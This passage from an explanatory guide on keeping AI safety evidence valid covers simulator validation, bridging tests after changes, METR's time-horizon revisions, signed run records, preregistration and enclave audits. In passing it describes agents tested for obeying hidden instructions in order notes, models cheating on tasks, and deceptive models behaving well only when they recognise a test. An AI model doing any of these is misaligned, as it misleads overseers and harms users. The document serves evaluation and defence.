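The simulator fails the last comparison. In the other four, its average gap is within the tolerance but always larger than the real one, which makes the shuttle look safer than it is. The real and simulated gaps also differ in spread, which the averages don't show. At 30 km/h on the dry track, the smallest real gap was 1.1 m and the smallest simulated gap was 1.5 m. The developer therefore adopts a safety margin and counts a simulated run as a pass only if the shuttle stops at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian.

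These results would mean little if the developer had adjusted the simulator's friction and brake settings to fit the same 25 track tests. Calibration and validation need separate data, for the same reason that evaluators shouldn't tune a prompt on the questions they use for their reported results.

The developer can now state that the simulator counts as validated for the gap in front of a crossing pedestrian, in daylight, at 10 to 30 km/h on dry asphalt and at 20 km/h on wet asphalt, with toolchain version 4.2. This assumes that nothing unusual happens between the tested speeds. The validation does not cover dusk, cyclists or whether passengers fall over when the shuttle brakes.

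Of the 200 scenarios, 150 fall within this range. The other 50 take place at dusk or on wet asphalt at other speeds.

| | In the range | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all ten runs | 141 | 39 | 180 |
| Mixed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Failed all ten runs | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In 9 of the 141 clean scenarios, at least one simulated gap was smaller than 0.5 m. The safety case can therefore cite 132 scenarios in which the shuttle stopped with the required margin every time, down from the original 180. The 39 clean scenarios outside the range provide little evidence of safety until the developer has matching track tests. The 11 mixed or failed scenarios outside the range still deserve investigation, because an unvalidated simulator can still correctly predict a danger.

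The evidence item should link to the simulated runs, the toolchain version and the validation report, which should link to the 25 track tests. An assessor can then pick any of the 132 scenarios and check which real measurements support it.

### When the simulator is itself a learned model

In conventional simulators, engineers write the equations and can inspect them. In a neural world model, a network instead learns from recordings to predict what the sensors will show after each action the tested system takes. In tests of language-model agents, another language model may play the customer or a colleague, or even stand in for a tool such as a booking system by generating plausible replies. NASA (2026) lists guidance on applying its simulation standard to AI models among the changes in its revised handbook.

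If the warehouse operator has a language model play the floor staff who message the dispatch agent, the run record needs to include a pinned snapshot of that model, as it does for a judge model. A more polite and precise replacement could make an unchanged agent fail less often. Using a model to play the staff also makes exact reruns difficult. An operator using a hosted model can replay stored messages, but they may no longer fit the conversation once the agent replies differently from last time.

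The simulated staff also need a variation study. The operator could run 100 tasks five times with one staff model and five times with another, keeping the agent the same. If the agent fails in 4% of the runs with the first and 11% with the second, the choice of staff model affects the result more than chance does, and reporting only the 4% would be misleading. Changing only the staff model's seed, or only its prompt, would help show where the variation comes from.

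Checking that a learned simulator is correct is harder because there are no equations to compare it with. The operator can still test for things that should never happen, such as a cart vanishing as it passes behind a pillar in a world model, or a simulated booking system confirming a reservation and then reporting that it doesn't exist. Deciding whether a run failed can also be difficult. A conventional simulator stores the position of every cart, so it can calculate whether two of them touched. If a world model produces only video, a person or a judge model has to decide, which adds another source of error.

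Validation then matters more. The operator should compare the simulated messages with real ones from the same kind of shift. If 30% of the real messages leave out the aisle number but only 4% of the simulated ones do, the test rarely covers situations where the agent has to ask for clarification. As with the shuttle, the operator should state a validated range, such as routine messages in English during day shifts. The claim depends on whether the agent makes the same mistakes with simulated staff as with real ones, so it isn't enough for the messages to sound realistic to a reader.

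The most serious difficulty is that the simulator and the tested system may make the same errors. Suppose there are 100 real scenes at dusk in which a person in dark clothing stands in the shuttle's path. The driving software fails to detect the person in 10 of them, and a world model that recreates the scenes leaves the person out of 10. If these errors are independent, both models fail on about one scene, and the simulation reveals roughly 9 of the software's 10 failures. If both models learned from the same recordings, which contained few people in dark clothing, they may fail on the same 10 scenes. The simulation would then reveal none of the software's failures.

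Simulated staff can cause the same problem. If the agent and the model playing the staff are copies of one language model, the simulated staff will tend to phrase requests in the way the agent understands best. Using a model from another vendor should help, although the two vendors may have trained on much of the same text. Real people can also play the staff in a sample of the tests, and engineers can write some scenarios by hand.

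The operator can also measure the problem directly by collecting failures that happened with real staff, recreating each situation in the simulator, and counting how many reappear. If only 6 of 20 do, thousands of simulated shifts without a failure would provide very little evidence about the kinds of mistake behind the other 14.

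## Deciding whether old evidence still holds after a change

The warehouse operator gathered its evidence in May. By September, the model's developer has released a new snapshot, an engineer has replaced the judge, and the simulator has a new version. The operator doesn't have the resources to rerun every test after every change, but if it reruns nothing, its safety case will soon describe a system that no longer exists. Part of the method engineers use to decide what to retest in conventional software also works for learned models.

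### Change-impact analysis

In change-impact analysis, engineers follow recorded links from a changed part to everything that depends on it. For example, the carts' braking code, which contains no learned model, must stop a cart within half a metre when its bumper touches something. One module implements this requirement, and six tests check that module. A docking routine that also calls the braking code has three more tests. An engineer who changes the braking code reruns those nine tests and keeps the results of the other 200.

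This works because one module can affect another only through a limited number of channels, such as function calls, shared data and timing. Engineers sometimes miss one. For example, if the new braking code takes longer to run, it may delay the obstacle sensor, which has no recorded link to braking. Once someone finds the channel, they can record the link.

The same weights help produce every reply a language model gives, so further training on one subject can change its replies about any other, including how it handles hidden instructions. Sculley and colleagues describe this problem in machine learning as "changing anything changes everything". For example, when Gao, Liang and Guestrin fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, its continuations of Wikipedia text changed. Their result shows that engineers can't assume that behaviour far from the training examples has stayed the same, though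 it doesn't show that the model became less safe, because they compared wording rather than harm.

Lee and colleagues add that the safety argument for a conventional system changes little between validation and the next design change. Developers of large models, however, keep discovering capabilities and failure modes after training, so old evidence can become inadequate even if the system has not changed.

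The operator can still use its links to find the evidence items that involve a changed part. A change to the floor map might involve 2 items out of 30, while a change to the weights involves every item that depends on the model's behaviour.

### Keep, bridge or rerun

For each of these items, the team has three options:

1. **Keep the evidence** if someone can show that the change cannot make the measured behaviour worse. Matching hashes can show this, as can proof that the changed code never runs in the relevant setting.
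2. **Run a bridging test** if the change could affect the result, both versions still run, and the claim could survive a small loss. A bridging test compares the old and new versions on a shared subset of tasks.
3. **Rerun the evaluation in full** if the old version is gone, if the claim concerns rare or severe failures, or if the bridging test fails.

A bridging test should change only one thing at a time, either the system or the harness.

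| What changed | Usual choice | How to compare | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Full rerun for safety claims, bridging test for routine performance scores | Old and new snapshots in the same harness | Keep the evidence if the hashes match |
| System prompt | Bridging test | Both prompts on a random subset, plus tasks aimed at the edited lines | Full rerun if the new prompt gives the agent more authority |
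| Safeguard | Bridging test | The same attacks and ordinary requests through both versions | Keep a result about harm if the new filter blocks everything the old one did; full rerun with fresh attacks if the filter is a new model |
| Scaffold | Bridging test | The same snapshot in both scaffolds | Full rerun for a claim that a capability is absent, since more retries or better memory could reveal it |
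| Judge model | Bridging test on stored outputs | Both judges score the same outputs, and people settle the disagreements | Re-score everything if the judges disagree too often |
| Task set | Bridging test | The same snapshots on the old and new sets | Keep results for unedited tasks; full rerun if the new set measures something different |
| Simulator | New validation, then bridging test | The new version against the track tests, then both versions on shared scenarios | Full rerun if the physics or sensor models have changed |

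The simulator needs validation first because two versions can agree with each other and share the same wrong value for friction.

Even a full rerun can miss a problem if the change lets the system do something new. If the warehouse agent gains a tool that unlocks fire doors, none of the 500 orders from May will test whether a hidden instruction can make the agent misuse it, so the team has to write new tasks that do.

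### Setting the acceptable loss before the test

A bridging test checks whether the new version could be so much worse than the old one that the safety claim no longer holds, rather than whether the two differ at all, which they nearly always do. Before the test, the team should therefore write down the largest acceptable decline and the number of tasks needed to rule out a larger one.

Suppose the operator claims that its agent dispatches at least 89% of ordinary orders correctly. In May the agent got 4,600 of 5,000 right, or 92%. The operator sets the acceptable loss at 2 points, which leaves 1 point for the uncertainty in the May result. It plans to give the same orders to both snapshots, and expects from a small trial that exactly one of the two will be right on about 8% of them. The number of orders it needs is roughly

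*n* = (1.645 + 0.84)² × *q* / *d*²

where *q* is the share of orders on which only one snapshot is right and *d* is the acceptable loss. The 1.645 limits the chance of accepting a loss of 2 points or more to 5%, and the 0.84 gives a snapshot that is just as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing. With *q* = 0.08 and *d* = 0.02, *n* is about 1,235, so the operator draws 1,250 of the 5,000 orders at random.

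The old snapshot is right and the new one wrong on 60 orders, and the reverse is true on 45. The new snapshot therefore gets 15 fewer orders right, a loss of 1.2 percentage points. The upper 95% bound on the loss is about 2.5 points, which exceeds the limit, so the bridging test fails and the operator reruns all 5,000 orders. A hurried team might have stopped at an ordinary significance test, which finds no clear difference (*p* ≈ 0.14). If the operator had chosen the limit after seeing these results, 3 points would have seemed reasonable, and the test would have passed.

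For rare failures, a bridging test may not reduce the amount of testing needed. In May, the agent obeyed a hidden instruction in 0.6% of orders. If both snapshots fail at that rate but on different orders, the operator needs about 3,000 orders to rule out an increase of half a percentage point, six times as many as in the original evaluation. The operator would do better to run the new snapshot on a larger set and compare the result with the absolute limit in the claim.

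Small losses also add up. If each update is compared only with the version before it and may be up to 2 points worse, five updates that are each 1.5 points worse will all pass, leaving the agent 7.5 points worse overall. The operator should compare every update with the version that the original claim was based on while that version still runs. After that, the operator should compare each new version with the absolute limit.

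### When the instrument changes: METR's time horizons

A model's published result can change while the model stays the same. METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 changed twice in early 2026. It was first 289 minutes, then rose to 320 minutes on 29 January, when METR (2026) released a revised evaluation, Time Horizon 1.1. The estimates for some other models changed much more. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

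METR had changed both the tasks and the software that runs them. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect. To separate the two changes, it ran three models on each combination of tasks and software. These are the estimated horizons in minutes:

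| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks raised the estimate with either software. Moving to Inspect lowered it on the old tasks and barely changed it on the new ones. METR also ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks in Inspect and got 270 minutes, so the rise to 320 didn't come from the software. METR concludes that most of the changes come from the new tasks and random noise.

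This is a good bridging test, although METR reports significance tests rather than an acceptable difference set in advance. METR's confidence intervals mostly reflect which tasks are in the suite, so they are too wide for judging a software change on the same tasks, and METR compared scores task by task instead. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, perhaps because Vivaria's scaffold and prompts suited them.

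METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and some would have needed a very different scaffold. METR also thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which slightly changes what it is estimating. The 289-minute figure is therefore an estimate on the older scale, and a claim should not mix the two scales.

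The second change was a correction. METR models the chance that an AI agent succeeds at a task as

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. METR (2026) explains that its software had wrongly included a penalty for steep curves, known as regularisation. The penalty flattened every curve, which tended to raise the 50% horizon of strong models and lower that of weak ones. METR removed the penalty on 3 March, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

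The correction required only a re-analysis of stored results, not new runs. If the full 20% cut applied to Opus 4.5, its 320 minutes would fall to 256, below the first estimate. The actual cut may be smaller, so anyone who needs the corrected value should compute it from METR's published data and code.

Other choices in the analysis also affect the estimate. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks no longer flattened the fitted curve. Excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the original estimate by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A handful of optimisation tasks caused most of that drop, which shows why the subset for a bridging test should be random.

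*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzes 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. A safety case that extrapolates from early growth in time horizons needs review even if every number in it is still current.

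### Finding, flagging and reissuing a claim

Suppose a company's safety case from December 2025 includes the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon below 8 hours, citing METR's 4 hours 49 minutes. (The company and the threshold are invented.)

The company first has to find every place that relies on the number. Searching for "4 h 49 min" can miss documents that give it as "289 minutes" or "nearly five hours". If each evidence item records its instrument and version, the company can search for "METR Time Horizon 1.0" instead. It then follows the links from each item to the claims it supports, and from those claims to any decisions that rest on them.

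Next it flags the evidence item, recording the date, the reason and who must resolve the flag. The claim remains visible but can't support a new decision until someone has reviewed it. The reason matters because a new version of the test makes the old number outdated, whereas a correction means the number was wrong even for the version that produced it. METR's fitting mistake predates the new suite, so it affected both the 289-minute and 320-minute figures.

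Finally, the company reissues the item with a new identifier and a link to the old version, which it keeps so that readers can see what earlier decisions relied on.

| Date | What METR did | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Added Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes, interval 110 to 1,268, version 1.0 |
| 29 January 2026 | Released version 1.1 | Supersedes the old item with 320 minutes, interval 170 to 729, version 1.1 |
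| 3 March 2026 | Corrected the fit | Flags the 320 minutes as wrong, recomputes it and issues the corrected item |
| 20 November 2026 | Changed the tasks again | Keeps the version 1.1 label and checks whether the new series covers the model |

The company also has to decide again whether the evidence supports the claim. Both estimates, 289 and 320 minutes, are below 8 hours (480 minutes), but their confidence intervals extend well above it, so the claim was too strong from the start. In the reissued version, the company should say that METR's estimate is below 8 hours but that its confidence interval includes longer horizons. In a note published by METR (2026) a week before the new suite, one of the main contributors to the original time-horizon paper warns that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

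METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a useful example of how to reissue results. The page names the two versions separately, links to the data and has a dated log of updates. However, the log entry for 3 March records a correction without listing which values changed or by how much. Old numbers can also remain on a carefully maintained page. In August 2026, the page's list of common questions still gave GPT-5 a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, which matches the old series. The January figure was 3 hours 34 minutes, and even a 20% cut would leave 2 hours 51 minutes.

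An instrument can also expire when models become too capable for it to measure reliably. METR (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated in a February progress report, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November change accompanied *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Evidence items therefore need an expiry date and a list of events that trigger a review, such as a new snapshot or a result near the top of the instrument's range.

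### Tracing the claims in a system card

The company could find the affected claims because its safety case had links. Developers mostly publish their safety claims without such links, in system cards, which are long prose documents that describe a model and the product around it. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues worked out the missing links for one card in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*. Two annotators collected 74 claims from the card and inferred the requirements behind them, and a third expert helped them agree on a final list of 22.

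Some requirements have much more support than others. The requirement that GPT-5 have little or no chemical or biological capability has 29 supporting claims, while the requirement that it be fair has one, a benchmark result. A requirement about research into users' emotional dependency has no direct evidence. Many claims also support several requirements, and Khuu and colleagues conclude that a change in one claim can affect up to 10 of the 22 requirements.

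A diagram of the argument about chemical and biological capability shows that half of its evidence concerns the safeguards. Someone who replaces a filter can use it to see how much of the argument needs to be checked again. Besides the safeguards, the chemical branch has only a threshold assessment, while the biological branch has three further lines of argument, so a failed filter would leave the chemical claim with less support than the biological one.

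Nine of the 22 requirements, such as producing fewer hallucinations, compare GPT-5 with earlier models. Each depends on measurements of both the new model and an earlier one, so whether it is met becomes doubtful if the developer changes the test and reruns it only on the new model.

The analysis covers a single card, and OpenAI didn't confirm the requirements, so another team might have inferred a different list. The three experts needed about ten hours of meetings over three weeks just to agree on the 74 claims. A developer could record the links with far less work while writing the card.

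### Safety cases that update themselves

Several researchers want software to maintain safety cases. In a dynamic safety case, claims are connected to live measurements, and new results change the claims' status. Lee and colleagues propose three linked tools: a builder that imports results from each round of testing, a validator that lets an assurance body check the case, and a registry that stores approved versions so that overseers can trace changes.

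Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, treat being up to date as a basic property of evidence, which they call temporal validity. In their framework, an organisation should act only if its confidence in a decision, given the evidence, exceeds a threshold it set beforehand. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model and both report 94% accuracy. Only one of them monitors for drift and logs each time a doctor overrules the model. If accuracy starts to fall, that hospital is much more likely to notice that its evidence has expired. The framework is conceptual, however, and doesn't prescribe a way to measure confidence.

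*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) presents the most concrete design. Each claim is a machine-readable record with a property, a description, a metric, a value, the test conditions, and evidence that includes a hash of the tested file. The records form a graph. When a file changes, the software rechecks everything downstream of it and reuses stored results for the rest. This is change-impact analysis again, and it misses any dependency that the graph doesn't record. For example, if two evaluations share a hosted judge that nobody entered in the graph, a change to the judge will not trigger a recheck.

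Zhao's software can also calculate a new value without a new test. In his example, a chatbot looks up answers in 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. The team adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80, and the software records the weighted average, 0.92. This average is a fair estimate for the documents but not for the chatbot's answers. If half the questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the material behind an answer is only 0.875.

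In another example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote. Zhao suggests the lower score as a conservative value for the pair, but it can be too high. If the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they never fail on the same input, the pair succeeds on only 40% of inputs. A team should therefore test a rule for combining scores before letting software apply it.

In Zhao's scenario, the chatbot's error rate rises from 2% to 5% after deployment. Software alerts the engineers when the rate passes 3% and restores the previous version when it passes 4%. The alert is clearly useful, but the rollback may not help. The likely cause is that users have started asking about topics the documents don't cover well, and the previous version may handle those no better. Zhao presents only one illustrative case study, so there is little evidence yet of how the framework would perform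 in a working organisation.

It is safer to let software withdraw support from a claim than renew it, because a wrong flag means someone spends an afternoon on an unnecessary check, while a wrong renewal may lead the operator to keep running a dangerous system. A sensible rule is to let software flag evidence by itself but require a named person to reinstate it. Zhao's design can accommodate this rule because it allows a signed expert review as a condition that the software cannot waive.

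A narrow test is harder to notice than an old one because it keeps producing fresh results. Suppose the warehouse operator runs its 500 order notes every night, all with the same clumsy hidden instruction. After a year it has 365 passes but no evidence of how the agent handles better-worded instructions. Developers may also have adjusted the agent to those notes, which would make each pass less informative. The operator should give the test an expiry date and have someone write new notes before then. It should also occasionally run the test on an agent with a known weakness, such as obeying politely worded hidden instructions. If that agent passes, the operator should flag every claim that relies on the test.

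## Letting outsiders check the evidence

Even if the warehouse operator keeps complete records and promptly withdraws outdated claims, its insurer has only the operator's word for it. Outsiders can check a result in several ways, which differ in cost, the access they need and the mistakes they can reveal.

### Five ways to check a result

Reading the report is the easiest check. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recalls two questions that guided a graduate-school journal club: "What was actually measured?" and "What claims does that support?" In the warehouse, the team measured how often the agent obeyed one clumsy wording of a hidden instruction. That result doesn't support a claim about hidden instructions in general. The insurer can notice this from the report alone if the report includes some of the order notes.

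| Check, from weakest and cheapest | What the insurer needs | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The report | Missing details, conclusions that go beyond the numbers | Anything the operator left out or got wrong |
| Re-analysing the logs | The run record and the scoring code | Scoring mistakes, odd exclusions, signs of cheating | Invented logs and runs without logs |
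| Watching a run | A place beside the engineers | Steps that staff do by hand, the wrong version of the system | Earlier runs, weak tasks |
| Rerunning the operator's harness | The harness, the tasks and access to the agent | Results that depend on luck or on the operator's own machines | Faults in the harness or tasks |
| Testing with an independent harness | Access to the agent, and its own tasks and experts | Weak tasks, poor elicitation | Mistakes that both teams make |

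The insurer can re-analyse a sample of the logs to save time, but a small sample may miss errors. If the scoring code gave the wrong score to 5 of the 500 transcripts, a random sample of 50 would have a 41% chance of including at least one of them. The insurer would have to read about 225 to raise that chance to 95%.

An insurer that watches a run can see unlogged actions by the operator's staff, such as restarting the agent whenever it hangs. But the operator can rehearse for a visit, so the insurer should choose the date or bring a few order notes of its own.

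The insurer can rerun the harness only if it works on other machines. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, cites a review of 24 benchmarks, 17 of which lacked easy-to-run scripts for replicating the published results.

An independent test is the strongest check and usually the most expensive. As a rough guide to the effort involved, NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute system, including 15 on the public report. That was a software security review, and evaluating a frontier model could take more or less time. The cheaper checks are still necessary after an independent test. If the insurer measured a failure rate of 4% on its own tasks, it would still have to read the operator's logs to learn that harness version 2.3 counted timeouts as passes.

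Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have white-box access, meaning access to a model's internal workings as well as its outputs, because a deceptive model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Apollo evaluates frontier models and would benefit from such access, but its argument also applies to evaluators who have nothing to gain. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness*, outside evaluators, including Apollo, METR and the US government's centre, currently lack the time and access for rigorous testing.

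### Protecting a record from later changes

A hash reveals a change only if someone has a trustworthy copy of the original hash. If the operator stores both the logs and their hash, it can edit the logs and replace the hash. The simplest remedy is to email the hash to the insurer on the day of the test.

A digital signature also shows who vouched for the record. The signer creates it with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, and any change to the record makes the signature invalid.

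Neither a hash nor a signature proves when the file existed, because the operator can write any date in the file. A timestamping service solves this by signing the hash together with the current time. Alternatively, the operator can submit the hash to a transparency log, a public list designed to let others detect whether anyone has removed or altered an entry.

Software engineers combine these tools to detect tampering on the way from source code to finished program. The in-toto project defines a format for signed statements that identify a file by its hash and describe, for example, which inputs and steps produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets levels of assurance for statements about how a program was built. The lowest build level only requires a team to supply such a statement, while the highest requires the build service to sign it with a key that the team's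 own build steps cannot reach. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supports a method for signing a model with one signature that covers a list of the hashes of all its files.

### From weights file to signed result

The warehouse operator could use these tools for its May evaluation as follows:

1. The model's developer signs the list of hashes for its weights files. The hash of the operator's copy starts with 9f3c.
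2. The people who wrote the 500 order notes sign the task set, whose hash starts with 2b71.
3. Just before the run, the test machine computes both hashes and checks both signatures. It also records the harness commit, a41f0c, and the hash of the environment image, which starts with 5e90.
4. The machine runs the test, puts all the logs in one archive and computes its hash, which starts with c8d2.
5. The machine signs a statement that run RUN-0512-3 used those weights, tasks, code and environment, and produced archive c8d2 with 3 failures in 500.
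6. The operator submits the statement to a transparency log, which records the date as 12 May 2026.

In October, the insurer downloads the archive, computes its hash and compares it with the one in the signed statement. It then checks the signature and the date, counts the failures in the logs, and confirms that evidence item EV-07 refers to the same run.

If an engineer has since changed a failure to a pass, the archive's hash no longer matches. The engineer could sign a new statement for the edited archive, but its entry in the transparency log would have a later date, and the May entry would still be there.

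The operator could still invent a result in May and sign it. One solution, drawn from the highest SLSA build level, is to keep the signing key away from the people who benefit from a good score. For example, the insurer could provide the test machine, or the key could be stored in secure hardware.

Even a perfect chain shows only that the record has not changed since somebody signed it. The signature on the May result would be just as valid if all 500 notes used the same clumsy wording, if the harness counted timeouts as passes, or if the operator had run the test five times and submitted only the best run.

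### Declaring the plan before the test

Preregistration makes it harder to report only the best run. Evaluators file a dated plan before they collect data, and readers later compare the report with it. Carro and colleagues built this into PREP-Eval, a protocol whose six phases cover goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions.

At step 3.2, the end of planning, the team submits its plan to a time-stamped repository. The plan includes what the team wants to find out, which tests it chose and why, and how it will analyse the data. At step 6.4, the last in the protocol, the team adds the final report and explains every departure from the plan. The team can keep the plan private and show it only to a regulator or review board, which suits hazardous tests.

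Suppose the warehouse team's plan, dated 10 May, specifies one final run of 500 orders and counts timeouts as failures. If the report then gives a failure rate of 0.6% that excludes timeouts, the insurer can see that the team changed the rule and ask for the rate under the original one, which is 1.4%. If the log archive contains five final runs, the insurer can ask why.

A team could still run the test first and file the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues think feedback on the plan discourages this, because the finished run becomes useless if a reviewer demands even a small change. A team could also file five plans and publish the results of only one. To catch this, the insurer needs a list of every plan the team has registered. It can also compare the reported runs with outside records. If the agent uses a hosted model, for example, the vendor's bill might show five times as many tokens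 as one run needs.

The usual objections to preregistration are that it takes too much work and prevents exploration. Carro and colleagues answer that much of this work has to happen anyway and is easier to do before data collection than after. They also allow exploration and changes of plan, as long as the team reports them. However, they don't recommend the protocol for very urgent, purely exploratory or routine evaluations.

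Most of the evidence that preregistration works comes from other fields. Carro and colleagues point to medicine and psychology, where it tends to reduce false positives. They tried the PREP-Eval protocol on six examples, but five were existing studies and the sixth was hypothetical. These examples show that the protocol fits different kinds of evaluation, but not that it reduces selective reporting.

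### Evidence that nobody can publish

Outsiders can check some evidence only in confidence. The table details the three disclosure tiers that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for conference papers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring criteria, data or a substitute, version identifiers and instructions for a rerun | A claim at full strength |
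| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but outsiders can review the evidence in confidence | Private access for reviewers; a public summary with reasons for the redactions | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | A public statement of the claim and of why no outsider can see the evidence | Background only, with no conclusion about thresholds or release |

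Authors could assign a claim to the wrong tier to avoid scrutiny, so reviewers check the choice. One paper can use all three tiers. Vishwarupe and colleagues' imaginary paper with 2,400 confidential prompts also makes a public claim that training raised the refusal rate on a published set of prompts from 71% to 94%. It mentions 90 days of monitoring without an escalation only as background. The confidential panel objects to the judge model's errors, and also objects that nobody tested the model with an agent scaffold or checked for evaluation awareness.

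Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a panel of five to seven people would need 40 to 60 hours in total per paper, or roughly 6 to 12 hours each. In that time, reviewers could examine the protocol, the threshold and a sample of the scores, but would have little time to design a new test. A confidential review is therefore usually closer to re-analysis than to replication, and a safety case should record which of the two took place.

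A developer can also let outsiders sample confidential logs without showing them everything. Suppose the warehouse operator publishes a list of 500 hashes, one per transcript. The insurer picks 50 hashes at random, the operator shows it only those transcripts, and the insurer checks that they match the hashes it picked. The operator then can't choose the most flattering transcripts to show, or edit them after publishing the list. The operator should add a long random string to each transcript before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess the contents of a short transcript and confirm the guess by hashing it.

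Even if the test questions are secret, the developer can usually publish a good description of the test. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for describing evaluations in developers' model reports. Its first version covers chemical and biological tests, and Vishwarupe and colleagues designed their claim inventory to be compatible with it. Readers can check a report more effectively against a standard like this because they can see which details are missing, but the standard can't show whether the reported details are true.

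### Testing inside secure hardware

Evaluators and developers often distrust each other for good reasons. A developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them, and an evaluator that receives the model's weights could leak them. Secure hardware lets them run a test together while keeping the questions hidden from the developer and the weights hidden from the evaluator.

The hardware provides a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. The chip can also prove which software it has loaded by signing a hash of the software with a key that never leaves the chip, a procedure called remote attestation.

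Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works in this way:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
2. The enclave starts up and proves that it is running the expected software.
3. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test code and data, so that only this enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and computes a single overall score.
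5. The enclave signs a statement that connects the hashes of the model, test code and data with the score, and publishes it in a transparency log.

The method can also connect the tested model to the deployed one. If the developer also serves the model from an enclave, each reply can come with a signed statement that the model with that hash and score produced it.

Schnabl and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which at the time ran on ordinary processors rather than graphics processors (GPUs). They compressed the model to 4 bits per weight to fit it into memory. The accuracy figures below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

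| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, four processor cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, one L40S GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU raised the cost much more. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this ratio matches the run without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of a GPU. An evaluation with 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

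Safety evidence from the compressed 4-bit model also may not apply to the original. The enclave can prove that someone made the 4-bit model from the original weights, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could deploy the original on the strength of an audit of the 4-bit model. The 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on the GPU comparison, partly because it also had a shorter context, so a safety case would need a bridging test between the two versions.

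Releasing only a single overall score keeps the test data secret, but it also means outsiders can't read the transcripts to look for refusals, cheating or scoring mistakes. The developer can't alter the signed score, but the design doesn't guard against someone blocking messages from the enclave, so a bad score might never reach the public log. The auditor should therefore keep its own list of the runs it took part in.

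Everyone also has to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave. Running the same test on hardware from different makers would let readers choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one enclave could leak the weights or the questions.

### From cryptographic proofs to double-blind tests

In 2024, South and colleagues proposed a method that uses zero-knowledge proofs instead of trusted hardware. These proofs let someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. A developer could use them to prove, without revealing the weights, that a model with a certain hash produced the reported answers. Generating the proofs takes a lot of computation, and Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

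Secure hardware has improved since the 2025 prototype. Schnabl and colleagues noted that GPUs with this protection couldn't yet work together, which limited the size of the model. NVIDIA now advertises systems that protect a workload across up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypt the connections between them.

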